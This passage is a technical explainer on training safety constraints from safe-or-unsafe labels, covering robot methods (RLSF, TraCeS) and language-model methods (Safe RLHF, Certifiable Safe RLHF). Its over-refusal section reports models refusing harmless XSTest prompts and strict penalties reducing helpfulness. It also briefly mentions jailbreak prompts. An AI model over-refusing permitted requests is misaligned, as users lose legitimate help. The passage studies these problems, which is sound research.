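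The recordings must also contain violations, because a program can't learn which states lead to a crash without examples of crashes. Those examples have to come from simulated crashes or recordings of past accidents.

The records must also show the step at which each violation happened, because the calculation works backwards from there. A single "unsafe" label for a whole run doesn't include that information.

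## How can a verdict on a whole trajectory be turned into a verdict on each step?

Suppose the owner watches a 500-step cleaning run in which the robot crosses a cord once, at step 312, and she labels the whole run "unsafe". To train a safety classifier for single steps, a program has to identify which of the 500 steps led to that label. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Chirra and colleagues count a run as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. An "unsafe" label therefore shows that at least one step was unsafe, but not which steps or how many.

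The same problem arises outside reinforcement learning, where it is called multiple-instance learning. The learner gets labels for bags of items but not for the items themselves. In an example from *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011), the bag is a molecule and the items are the shapes it can take. In the classical version, a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive item, just as a run is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step.

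### The exact loss and a simpler substitute

Let $p_t$ be the classifier's estimate that the pair at step $t$ is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its estimated probability of being safe is the product $\prod_t p_t$. The usual way to fit such a model is to penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that the person chose:

$$L=\begin{cases}-\sum_t \ln p_t & \text{if the label is safe,}\\[2pt] -\ln\big(1-\prod_t p_t\big) & \text{if the label is unsafe.}\end{cases}$$

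If each of the ten steps in a segment has an estimated 0.9 probability of being safe, the product is 0.35, so the predicted probability that the segment contains an unsafe step is already 0.65. An "unsafe" label therefore adds a loss of only $-\ln 0.65$, or 0.43.

Training with this loss can identify which step made a segment unsafe. If a segment with a hallway and a cord crossing is labeled unsafe, and another with only the hallway is labeled safe, the loss reaches zero only when the classifier labels the hallway safe and the crossing unsafe.

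Long segments cause problems. If the classifier gives each of 500 steps a 0.9 probability of being safe, the product is about $10^{-23}$. An "unsafe" label then adds almost nothing to the loss, and the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the classifier, almost disappears. If the classifier is instead almost certain that an unsafe segment is safe, the gradient becomes very large. Chirra and colleagues ran a few training steps with this loss on whole trajectories and found that the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

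For unsafe segments, their algorithm RLSF replaces $1-\prod_t p_t$, the probability that at least one step is unsafe, with $\prod_t(1-p_t)$, the probability that every step is. The loss on the ten-step segment is now $-10\ln 0.1$, or 23.0, 54 times its previous value. Chirra and colleagues prove that the new loss is never lower than the exact one, so a classifier that does well on it also does well on the exact loss. However, the new loss penalises the classifier for calling the hallway safe whenever the hallway appears in an unsafe segment.

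### Each step inherits its segment's label

The substitute loss is a sum over single steps, which makes training simple. RLSF copies each segment's label to all its steps and trains an ordinary classifier on the copies. If the classifier fits them as well as possible, its estimate for a pair is the share of the pair's appearances that fall in safe segments:

$$\hat p(s,a)=\frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)},$$

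where $d_g$ and $d_b$ count the pair's appearances in safe and unsafe segments. A truly unsafe pair never appears in a correctly labelled safe segment, so it scores 0. A safe pair that appears 30 times in safe segments and 50 times in unsafe ones scores $30/80=0.375$. This is below RLSF's cutoff of one half, so the pair gets a cost of 1.

If the labels contain no errors, this verdict is wrong, because a single appearance in a safe segment proves that the pair is safe. Labelling errors make that proof unreliable. Suppose the labeller gets 14 per cent of segments wrong at random. An unsafe pair will then score about 0.14 after many appearances, and RLSF will still classify it as unsafe. A program that accepts one safe label as proof would classify the pair as safe the first time a segment containing it is mislabelled. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey, notes that some algorithms,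 especially those built on the classical rule, rely heavily on correct bag labels.

The cutoff can be a value other than one half, as long as it lies above the labeller's error rate, where the scores of unsafe pairs end up, and below the scores of the safe pairs. In the example, a cutoff of 0.25 would classify both pairs correctly.

Longer segments lower the scores of safe pairs. Suppose every other step in a segment of $k$ steps has an independent chance $q$ of being unsafe. A safe pair's score then tends towards $(1-q)^{k-1}$. If 1 per cent of steps are unsafe, the score drops below one half once segments are longer than 69 steps, and RLSF would classify every pair as unsafe. With 500-step segments, the score stays above one half only if fewer than about 0.14 per cent of the policy's steps are unsafe. Real violations tend to cluster, which helps because 50 unsafe steps in one run affect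 only that run's labels.

When the pairs in a run are independent, more data will eventually separate safe pairs from unsafe ones, even if their scores are close. Blum and Kalai, in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, proved that a learner can treat bag labels as item labels with random errors in one direction. Their result requires the items in a bag to be independent, and the steps of a trajectory are not. If the robot has fallen down the stairs every time it entered the landing, the landing appears only in unsafe runs and scores 0, however many of those runs the owner labels. To separate the landing from the stairs, the program needs a run in which the robot enters the landing and turns away.

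This dependence is useful for trapped states. Every run that enters one eventually crashes, so the state gets an "unsafe" label every time, as long as the segment includes the crash. RLSF will then avoid the state without the backward calculations. But it will also avoid the harmless floor at the bottom of the stairs if the robot only gets there by falling.

### Why the errors are cautious

Chirra and colleagues calculate how far the learned cost overstates the true one. For a policy $\pi$, the difference between the expected totals is

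$$J_{\hat c}(\pi)-J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{(s_t,a_t)\text{ is safe and } d_b(s_t,a_t)>d_g(s_t,a_t)\}\Big]\ \ge 0 .$$

The sum counts visits to safe pairs that mostly appeared in unsafe segments. It can't be negative, so a policy that meets the cost threshold under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost.

This guarantee holds if every label is correct, the labelled data include every pair, and the classifier fits each one as well as possible. None of these conditions is easy to meet. If a rug hides a cord, the crossing will appear in segments labelled safe and may score above one half. A pair missing from the data has no score. A neural network doesn't keep a separate count for each pair, so it may give a cord crossing the score of a similar-looking crossing over the edge of a rug.

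Caution reduces reward. In Car Circle, a task in which a simulated car circles inside a boundary, the researchers raised the cost threshold by a constant to offset the overestimate, and larger constants gave better results. The guarantee holds only if the constant is no larger than the overestimate, whose size isn't known in advance.

Some overestimates of cost are also harder to correct than underestimates. The agent avoids regions where the learned cost is too high, so nobody labels them again. If the cost is too low, the agent enters the region, acts unsafely, and gets a label that corrects the error. Chirra and colleagues suspect this feedback loop made policies too cautious when RLSF kept only its latest 100,000 labelled steps, about two rounds of data. Forgetting older labels may also have contributed.

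### Choosing trajectories to label

RLSF's novelty sampling asks only about trajectories with enough new states, which it recognises by codes that haven't appeared in the labelled data. The code for a state $s$ is a list of $n$ signs, $\mathrm{sgn}(As)$, where $A$ is a matrix of random numbers. States that point in similar directions usually get the same code. For instance, two states at an angle of 9 degrees agree on any one sign with probability 0.95 and on all of a 20-sign code with probability 0.36, so a longer code makes finer distinctions. (The published pseudocode has the test for new codes the wrong way round.)

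In the comparison mentioned earlier, novelty sampling used about 1,950 trajectories and beat four alternatives with budgets of 2,000. Two of the alternatives chose trajectories at random, and two used entropy sampling, which picks the trajectories on which the classifier's estimates are closest to 50:50. In each pair, one version collected the same number of labels in every round, and the other collected fewer as training went on. Entropy sampling beat random sampling, and the decreasing schedule beat the constant one.

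Each result is an average of only three runs. The classifier was less accurate on new trajectories than on familiar ones, which gives the explanation some separate support. A classifier can be confidently wrong about a new state, and entropy sampling would miss that error.

The rule uses only states because extending it to state-action pairs made performance worse. As a result, RLSF won't request a label for a dangerous new action if the robot takes it in a familiar state.

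### What RLSF achieved by 2024

Chirra and colleagues presented RLSF at NeurIPS in 2024. The most informative comparison is with SIM, which doesn't assign credit to steps. SIM, from *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023), labels whole trajectories good or bad according to their reward and total cost, and trains the policy to imitate the good ones and avoid the bad ones. The table shows six tasks on which RLSF also received only one label per trajectory. The last column gives the reward of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost.

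| Task | RLSF reward | SIM reward | RLSF unsafe steps | SIM unsafe steps | Reward with true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 36.4 | 22.3 | 1.9% | 35.2% | 45.3 |
| Car Circle | 9.4 | 6.3 | 0.54% | 4.5% | 14.3 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 16.1 | 2.2 | 0.01% | 13.3% | 22.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,113 | 257 | 0.06% | 0% | 2,787 |
| Hopper | 1,409 | 990 | 0.29% | 0% | 1,705 |
| Walker2d | 2,783 | 993 | 0.05% | 0% | 2,947 |

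Assigning credit to steps helped RLSF, which earned more reward than SIM on every task. Where SIM was slightly safer, it earned much less reward. SIM had the advantage of more labels, one for each of the roughly 10,000 trajectories it generated, while RLSF used about 650 to 4,200 on these tasks.

The researchers report that RLSF earned at least about 80 per cent of the reward earned by an agent trained with the true cost on seven of the 11 benchmark tasks, even though the true-cost figures come from the best run.

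Credit assignment is easier in these six tasks because the agent must stay on one side of a boundary or below a speed limit, so a competent policy can complete a whole run without a violation. The tasks with small obstacles (Goal and Push) and the three driving scenarios used single-step segments, so they don't test credit assignment. In the driving scenarios, the untrained policy was so unsafe that an evaluator would have labelled every long segment unsafe. With longer segments on Point Goal, the overestimate grew and performance dropped significantly.

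Single-step segments require a huge number of labels. For Point Goal, the evaluator saw 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, which required about 7.9 million labels. One person working without a break would need more than a year to provide them at the 14 ratings a minute that White and colleagues measured. Labeling every step was practical only because a script supplied the labels, as in all the RLSF experiments.

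Another agent can train with a learned cost for each step, which it can't do with a verdict on a whole trajectory. The researchers trained Doggo, a four-legged robot, with the cost learned from a simple "Point" agent, after leaving the Point agent's readings of its own body out of the classifier. On the Circle task, Doggo acted unsafely on 0.18 per cent of steps, compared with 0.63 per cent under the true cost, but it earned about a quarter less reward. On the Goal task, its cost was 37.3, below the limit of 40, and it earned about a sixth less reward.

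Later methods apply the same idea to recordings, without letting the agent act during training. *SafeMIL* (2025) adds up the predicted cost of the steps in each trajectory, averages the totals over a bag of trajectories, and fits the cost to the bag's label. It then imitates the unlabelled recordings that look preferable. *OSIL* (2026) estimates the probability that each state-action pair comes from behaviour that people reject, and uses that probability as the cost in a CMDP.

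### How long should a segment be?

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) study theoretically how segment length affects learning. They divide an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments. At the end of each segment, the agent gets either the segment's total reward with some noise or a yes-or-no answer. The probability of a "yes" is a logistic function of the total. They measure regret, the expected reward the agent loses during learning by not yet following the best policy.

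With numeric totals, the number of segments hardly matters. With yes-or-no answers, the bound on regret contains the factor

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\Big),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty at a step. For an episode of 100 steps with $r_{\max}=0.1$, the factor is 148 if the person judges the whole episode, 2.7 if she judges five segments, and 1.6 if she judges ten. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few cuts. Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size. Over a long segment, the total can be so high or low that the answer is almost always the same, and one better or worse action hardly changes it.

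Learning from one label per episode is still possible. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm for it, assuming that the labels follow a model with unknown parameters. But the exponential factor can make this learning very slow.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to large state spaces and lets the algorithm choose where to cut the recording. Equal segments give the best bound, and cutting according to the features of the states changes it little. Because this result concerns only one upper bound, cutting at meaningful places, such as the moment the robot enters a new room, might still help in practice.

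Neither result applies directly to safety labels. In both models, high reward in one part of a segment can make up for low reward in another, but cleaning more floor does not make up for a fall down the stairs. Length has a similar effect, though. If 1 per cent of steps are unsafe, independently of each other, about half of all 69-step segments are safe, so the program learns a good deal from the owner's answer. It learns almost nothing from her answer about a 500-step run, because more than 99 per cent of those runs are unsafe.

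### A running probability of no violation

TraCeS, a method that Low and colleagues published at the ICML conference in 2026, covers a case that the any-unsafe-step rule leaves out. A passenger may accept a few seconds outside the lane but reject a trip that spends too long there, so no single step makes the trip unacceptable. TraCeS assumes that the labeller has a hidden standard of this kind, but it doesn't require knowing how much each step counts towards her limit or what that limit is.

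The method does assume that a violation is irreversible. Once a trajectory has become unacceptable, nothing the agent does later makes it acceptable again. If $P_t$ is the estimated probability that no violation has happened by step $t$, then $P_t$ can only stay the same or fall. TraCeS writes it as a product of factors, one for each step:

$$P_t=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\Delta_k,\qquad \Delta_k=\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}\in[0,1],\qquad P_{-1}=1 .$$

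Suppose the estimated probability that the trajectory is safe is 0.98, 0.97, 0.20 and 0.19 after four successive steps. Dividing each probability by the previous one, starting from 1, gives factors $\Delta_k$ of 0.98, 0.99, 0.21 and 0.95, so the third step accounts for nearly all of the drop. TraCeS uses $-\ln\Delta_k$ as the cost of a step, which gives 0.02, 0.01, 1.58 and 0.05.

RLSF gives a state-action pair the same cost whenever it occurs. But if the hidden limit is 25 unsafe steps, the twenty-sixth breaks it, while an identical third step does not. TraCeS therefore uses a recurrent network, which reads the trajectory in order and keeps a short summary of the steps so far. The policy receives the same summary, so it can choose safer actions as the agent approaches the limit.

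The researchers train this network with the exact loss that Chirra and colleagues found unusable. They add logarithms instead of multiplying small numbers, and keep each step's logarithm at or above −7. Most of their experiments also include labels at checkpoints within the trajectory, so the network learns from short stretches as well as long ones. The failed gradient test therefore doesn't rule out the exact loss in general.

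### Requiring a share of acceptable trajectories

TraCeS requires the policy to produce acceptable trajectories with probability at least $d$, which the researchers usually set to 0.9. PPO-Lagrangian, which they use to train the policy, needs a sum of step costs instead of a product of probabilities. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so it is enough to require

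$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t -\ln\Delta_t\Big]\le -\ln d .$$

When $d$ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.105. This condition is stricter than the original one. Suppose the estimator gives 90 per cent of a policy's trajectories a 100 per cent chance of being acceptable and the rest a 1 per cent chance. The average probability is 0.901, which meets the original requirement. But the average cost is 0.46, more than four times the limit. To meet the limit, the policy would have to reduce the share of bad trajectories to about 2.3 per cent.

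Low and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the two conditions, but they acknowledge that it is loose, and it is not useful for long runs. For a trajectory of 100 steps, the lower limit of −7 on each logarithm allows the bound to grow by a factor of about $e^{1400}$. The strictness does not depend on this bound, but it protects people only if the estimator's probabilities are accurate.

TraCeS uses the estimator's uncertainty to choose trajectories for labelling. For each step, the network outputs a range of possible costs. The program adds these up over the trajectory and divides the standard deviation of the total by its mean. A trajectory with an expected cost of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 1, while one with an expected cost of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.2. The rule favours high scores, so it tends to pick trajectories that look acceptable but might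 not be, which is where false-safe errors occur. It can still miss an error if the network's estimated uncertainty is low.

### How well TraCeS works

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks, with eight runs of each. A script rejected a trajectory once its true cost exceeded 25. The average cost of the final policies stayed within this limit on every task. PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true cost and limit, exceeded the limit on five tasks, probably because its penalty makes the cost swing around the limit. A simple baseline that estimated the step costs and the limit separately exceeded it on seven.

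RLSF could run on eight of the tasks. It was told the limit, while TraCeS was not.

| Task | Reward: TraCeS | Reward: RLSF | Cost: TraCeS | Cost: RLSF | Labelled trajectories: TraCeS | Labelled trajectories: RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 43.2 | 41.9 | 16.2 | 1.6 | 5,830 | 3,244 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.1 | 39.9 | 19.8 | 2.6 | 5,465 | 3,422 |
| CarCircle1 | 17.4 | 14.3 | 11.3 | 33.8 | 4,005 | 7,479 |
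| CarCircle2 | 15.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 20.2 | 4,341 | 7,601 |
| Ant | 2,885 | 2,221 | 19.5 | 5.8 | 4,657 | 9,036 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,373 | 2,469 | 22.4 | 0.5 | 2,749 | 4,349 |
| Hopper | 1,611 | 1,578 | 17.1 | 20.4 | 2,993 | 6,690 |
| Walker2d | 2,211 | 2,798 | 24.1 | 0.3 | 5,735 | 15,227 |

TraCeS earned more reward on six tasks and used fewer labelled trajectories on six, while RLSF had a much lower cost on five. If any cost up to the limit of 25 is acceptable, RLSF's extra caution often has no benefit, but on Walker2d and HalfCheetah it was both safer and earned more reward.

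The comparison isn't quite fair to RLSF, because both methods received labels that depended on the total cost so far. A stretch labelled "safe" could therefore contain unsafe steps, whereas RLSF was designed for labels where "safe" means that every step is safe. On the other hand, the advantage in labels shrinks when the budgets are similar. With slightly fewer labelled trajectories than RLSF on both PointCircle tasks, TraCeS earned about the same reward at a higher cost. With 10,000 labelled trajectories on Walker2d, it earned 17 per cent less reward than RLSF did with 15,227.

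The counts in the table also leave out some of the labelling. Both methods first trained on labelled recordings from an existing dataset, which gave the TraCeS estimator an accuracy of 89 to 97 per cent before the agent began to learn. On the Circle tasks and the four running robots, each trajectory then had a label every 20 steps, or up to 50 labels in a run of 1,000 steps. Since a violation is irreversible, a person would only have to mark the first checkpoint at which the run had become unacceptable, and the program could fill in the other labels.

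A more basic problem is that the benchmark tables report average cost, while TraCeS constrains the share of acceptable trajectories. The average of 24.1 on Walker2d could come from about half the trajectories costing 26 and the rest costing 22. Only about half would then be acceptable, far below the required 90 per cent.

### Which parts of the method matter

With a budget of 1,000 labelled trajectories, TraCeS still kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks, while the simple baseline did so on two. Choosing the 1,000 trajectories at random instead of by uncertainty raised the average cost above the limit on Hopper (from 18.0 to 31.1) and BallRun (from 24.3 to 30.8). Choosing by uncertainty also brought more reward on ten of the 12 tasks, though most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

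The initial training on recordings was helpful but not essential. When the researchers left it out on four tasks, the average cost stayed below 25 on all of them, but the reward was lower than in the main experiments.

Labels within the trajectory mattered more. The next table shows the average cost with 1,000 labelled trajectories and different gaps between checkpoints.

| Task | Every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps |
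|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 | 28.3 | 22.6 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 24.5 | 26.3 |
| Walker2d | 22.6 | 29.6 | 28.0 |

Ant did well throughout, but every other task exceeded the limit at one or both of the wider gaps. With 5,000 labelled trajectories and only one label at the end of each, the average cost was 50.8 on HalfCheetah and 26.6 on AntRun, while Ant and CarRun stayed within the limit. A verdict on the whole trajectory is therefore sometimes enough, but the strongest results come from an easier problem in which the labeller also indicates roughly when the violation happened.

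Varying the required share $d$ between 0.8 and 0.99 made little difference, except that Hopper's cost rose slightly above the limit at 0.8. At 0.5, cost exceeded the limit on all four tasks tested. When the researchers raised the hidden limit from 25 to 50, TraCeS adapted to the new labels and kept cost within the new limit on all four tasks they tried.

Like RLSF, TraCeS is designed to produce a policy that is safe at the end of training. The agent can act unsafely while the estimator is still learning, so Low and colleagues suggest adding a safety filter where that would be unacceptable.

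### What the credits identify

The step costs that TraCeS learns usually peak near the step at which the true total passes 25, and they tend to be low on steps whose true cost is zero. The researchers checked this against the simulator's cost, which the method never saw. This result is good evidence that the estimator can find roughly when a trajectory became unacceptable.

That moment is not the same as the cause. If a car breaks the speed limit on 26 steps, each step contributes equally to the total, but the peak should come at the last one. A designer who looked only at the peaks might conclude that the first 25 were harmless. Low and colleagues describe the credits as surrogates useful for control and don't claim to recover the hidden cost.

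A single label can't determine each step's factor. If a two-step run has a probability of 0.2 of being acceptable, the factors could be 0.2 and 1, 1 and 0.2, or about 0.45 each. Labels at checkpoints narrow this down, and so do other trajectories in which one of the steps occurs without the other. If the robot has crossed a cord every time it entered the bedroom, the estimator may give a low factor to steps on the bedroom carpet instead of to crossing the cord. The robot will then stay out of the bedroom, but it may cross the cord if the owner moves it to the living room.

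The labels also contain no information about what happens after the first violation, because every later label is "unsafe" whatever the agent does. Any factors for those later steps therefore fit the labels equally well, and a robot that has already run over a cord may have little reason to avoid the next one, or the stairs. If the owner cares about those steps, she has to judge them separately, for example by starting a new segment after each violation.

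## How are safe-or-unsafe labels used to train language models?

When a language model answers a user, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the model is the policy. A safety label on a response is therefore a label on a state-action pair. In most training, the episode ends after one response, so the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Gong and colleagues note that researchers usually treat this as a contextual bandit problem, a decision problem with a single step. There are no later steps to keep safe, so the problem of viable states doesn't arise.

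A response is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and one label covers all of them. The usual training method applies the whole penalty at the last token, and the learning algorithm then estimates which earlier tokens contributed to it.

### Separate judgements of help and harm

Many developers train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses with a high predicted reward. A single comparison combines judgments about helpfulness and harm. If a user asks how to break into a car, detailed instructions are more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, and annotators have to decide for themselves which matters more.

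*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators first labelled each response safe or harmful. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. The annotators then compared responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels trained a cost model $C$.

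For each pair, let $y_h$ be the response that the annotator judged more harmful and $y_l$ the other one. The label $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a safe one, the reverse of the signs used for $f^{\star}$. The loss for the pair is

$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_l)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_h\,C(y_h)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first term is small when the more harmful response has the higher cost. The other two are small when harmful responses have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs.

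### How the label fixes the zero point

The comparison term depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 100 to the cost of every response would leave it unchanged. The cost model therefore can't learn the threshold between safe and harmful responses from comparisons alone, and needs the labels to set it.

Suppose response A refuses to help with breaking into the car and response B gives instructions. The annotator labels A safe and B harmful, and judges B more harmful. Two possible cost models both put B's cost 2 above A's:

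| Cost of A | Cost of B | Comparison loss | Label loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.13 | 1.36 | 1.49 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Training favours the second model, which puts response A on the safe side of zero and response B on the harmful side. If the annotator had labelled both responses harmful, the label losses would be 0.36 for the first model and 1.63 for the second, and training would favour the first.

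Dai and colleagues explain the label terms with an imagined response $y_0$ that lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Labelling a response harmful then amounts to judging it more harmful than $y_0$. Nobody has to write $y_0$, because only its cost enters the formula. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the same kind of imagined response.

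The comparisons also supply some of the information about severity that yes-or-no labels lack, since an annotator can rank two harmful responses. But annotators only rank responses to the same prompt, so the data contains no direct comparison of severity between, for example, a harmful answer about stealing a car and one about poison.

### What an average constraint permits

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to enforce with neural networks because the requirement covers every response the model could write. Dai and colleagues therefore constrained the average cost instead, and trained the language model with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier, much as RLSF does.

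Safe RLHF constrains the average cost, so safe responses can compensate for harmful ones. Suppose the threshold is −3, and nine responses out of ten have a cost of −4 while the tenth has a cost of 6. The average is exactly −3, so the model meets the constraint although one response in ten is clearly harmful. With the 0/1 cost used for robots, a safe step costs 0 and can't offset an unsafe one, so the threshold at least limits the number of unsafe steps. Safe RLHF's costs can be negative, so a model can meet the constraint by making its refusals even more cautious without changing its harmful responses.

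The choice of threshold also matters, because in this cost model a response with a cost of 0 has an even chance of being labelled "harmful", while one with a cost of −3 has about a 5 per cent chance. A threshold of 0 therefore requires only that the average response be on the boundary between safe and harmful.

### What Safe RLHF achieved

In 2023, Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave harmful responses to 53.08 per cent of their test prompts. After the third round, the figure was 2.45 per cent. Human judges also compared the models' responses, and their choices gave the final model an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) 238 points higher than Alpaca's for harmlessness and 364 points higher for helpfulness. Those gaps correspond to winning about 80 per cent of comparisons for harmlessness and 89 per cent for helpfulness.

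The result shows that a model can become much safer without becoming less useful, at least if it starts out as weak as Alpaca. It is weaker evidence about the threshold's effect, because either of two changes could have made the model safer. Dai and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0 in the first round to −3 in the second and third, and from the second round they also added prompts that their own researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

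The Safe RLHF paper also tested a fixed weight on cost in place of the multiplier. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness for harmlessness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

Safe RLHF soon became a baseline for newer methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and proposes a method that provides one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists other successors, including SafeDPO, which replaces the reinforcement learning with supervised training. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

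### Do the comparisons help or get in the way?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the cost model would be better without comparisons. An annotator who compares two safe responses must mark one as more harmful, and the loss then raises that response's cost. A prompt with $k$ responses has $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels, so Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons outweigh the labels as $k$ grows. In their example, the less harmful of two safe responses has a cost of −0.9, and about five responses to the prompt are enough to push the other's cost up to 0.1, on the harmful side of zero.

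Unlike in the example, every comparison in the loss that Dai and colleagues published comes with the labels of both responses, so adding comparisons also adds labels. Repeating the calculation with one label term for each comparison gives the second response a cost of −0.45, which still classifies it as safe. More generally, if annotators never rank a safe response as more harmful than one they labelled harmful, the costs that minimise the published loss are negative for every safe response. A neural network may still misclassify individual responses, because it can't set each cost separately.

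The experiments are a more serious challenge. Pandit and colleagues trained a cost model on 2,500 responses with safe-or-unsafe labels and no comparisons. They also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty, which applies only while the average cost is above the threshold. They then tested each change separately, and human judges rated the resulting models' responses:

| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
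|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrange multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Labels only | Lagrange multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Labels only | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Dai and colleagues had found the opposite. Harmlessness improved much less when they used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost than when they used their combined model. Neither experiment settles the question. Pandit and colleagues changed the training data along with the loss, and they took their test prompts from the collection they had built for their own method, which includes many jailbreak prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A fair test would fit both losses to the same responses and labels.

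The advantage was also smaller against newer methods. Human judges compared responses to 1,172 prompts, with ties counting as half a win. On harmlessness, the new method won 59.5 per cent of comparisons with Safe RLHF, but only 51.9 and 51.3 per cent of those with two versions of SACPO, a 2024 method.

Pandit and colleagues state that their constraint also limits the average cost, not the cost of each response, although their title uses the word "certifiable". But their costs lie between 0 and 1, so safe responses can't have negative costs that offset harmful ones. If the average is limited to 0.05, for example, at most one response in ten can have a cost of 0.5 or more.

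### Over-refusal and the price of strictness

A language model can be so cautious that it refuses harmless requests. XSTest, a benchmark for this problem, has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words in them and 200 harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues ran it on both trained models, and human judges decided which responses were appropriate:

| Trained model | Harmless prompts answered correctly | Harmful prompts refused correctly |
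|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 221 of 250 | 179 of 200 |
| Labels only, fixed penalty | 225 of 250 | 191 of 200 |

Both models failed on at least a tenth of the harmless prompts, presumably mostly by refusing. They differed much less here than on the researchers' own prompts.

The two cost models differed far more than the language models trained with them. On another set of 1,000 prompts, Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 of the Safe RLHF responses as safe, although human judges considered at least 714 of them safe. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical", which raise the predicted cost even in a refusal. That is plausible, but Dai and colleagues had reported that their cost models matched annotators' labels on 85 to 96 per cent of their own test data. A drop this large could also come partly from how Pandit and colleagues, who were testing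 a competitor's method, ran the older model.

In the experiments, nearly half of the previously unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts became safe when the penalty weight varied between 3 and 10. With a stricter, fixed weight of 30, every response was classified as safe, but many became much less helpful. The cost model made these classifications, so the results would not show any harm that it missed.

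Strictness also depends on the labelling instructions. Pandit and colleagues labelled a response unsafe if it contained anything that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's apparent intent. A model trained on these labels would probably refuse both a locksmith's apprentice and a burglar who asked the same question about picking locks. Changing the threshold can't correct this, because the labels don't distinguish between the two users.

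### From single responses to conversations

Dai and colleagues acknowledged that their method covered only single exchanges. In a longer conversation, a user can ask for a dangerous procedure one harmless-looking step at a time. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) therefore models conversations that can continue indefinitely. The state is the prompt together with the conversation so far. Each reply has hidden helpfulness and harmlessness values between 0 and 1. The policy must maximise total discounted helpfulness while keeping expected total discounted harmlessness at or above a level $b$.

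Their method learns no reward or cost model. Instead, it asks people three kinds of question, each with two possible answers:

1. Which of these two conversations is more helpful?
2. Which of them is more harmless?
3. Is this conversation harmless?

The third answer is a safety label on a trajectory. If $R(\tau)$ is the total harmlessness of conversation $\tau$, the model assumes that

$$\Pr(\text{label is harmless})=\sigma\big(R(\tau)-b\big).$$

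Liu and colleagues point out that this is the same as comparing the conversation with an imagined one whose harmlessness is exactly $b$. As in LoBiSaRL, the share of "harmless" labels gives an estimate of the hidden score. Here, that score is the distance between the conversation's total and $b$. The average of these estimates over many conversations shows how far the policy is from the limit, and the Lagrange multiplier rises or falls accordingly.

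Under this approach, $b$ is the evaluators' own standard. A designer who wants a stricter limit has to give the evaluators stricter instructions or require a margin above $b$.

Both 2026 theory papers connect the third question to Chatterji and colleagues' work on learning from one label per episode. That work supplies the logistic model of a label on a whole trajectory, but without the threshold $b$ or an imagined trajectory. Safe RLHF already included the imagined comparison, as the response $y_0$. Chatterji and colleagues maximise the probability of a "good" label, while the newer methods only require the average score to meet a limit. If half of all conversations score 2 above $b$ and the other half score 2 below it, the policy meets the limit, although evaluators would call the second half harmless only 12 per cent of the time.

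### How fast the primal-dual method learns

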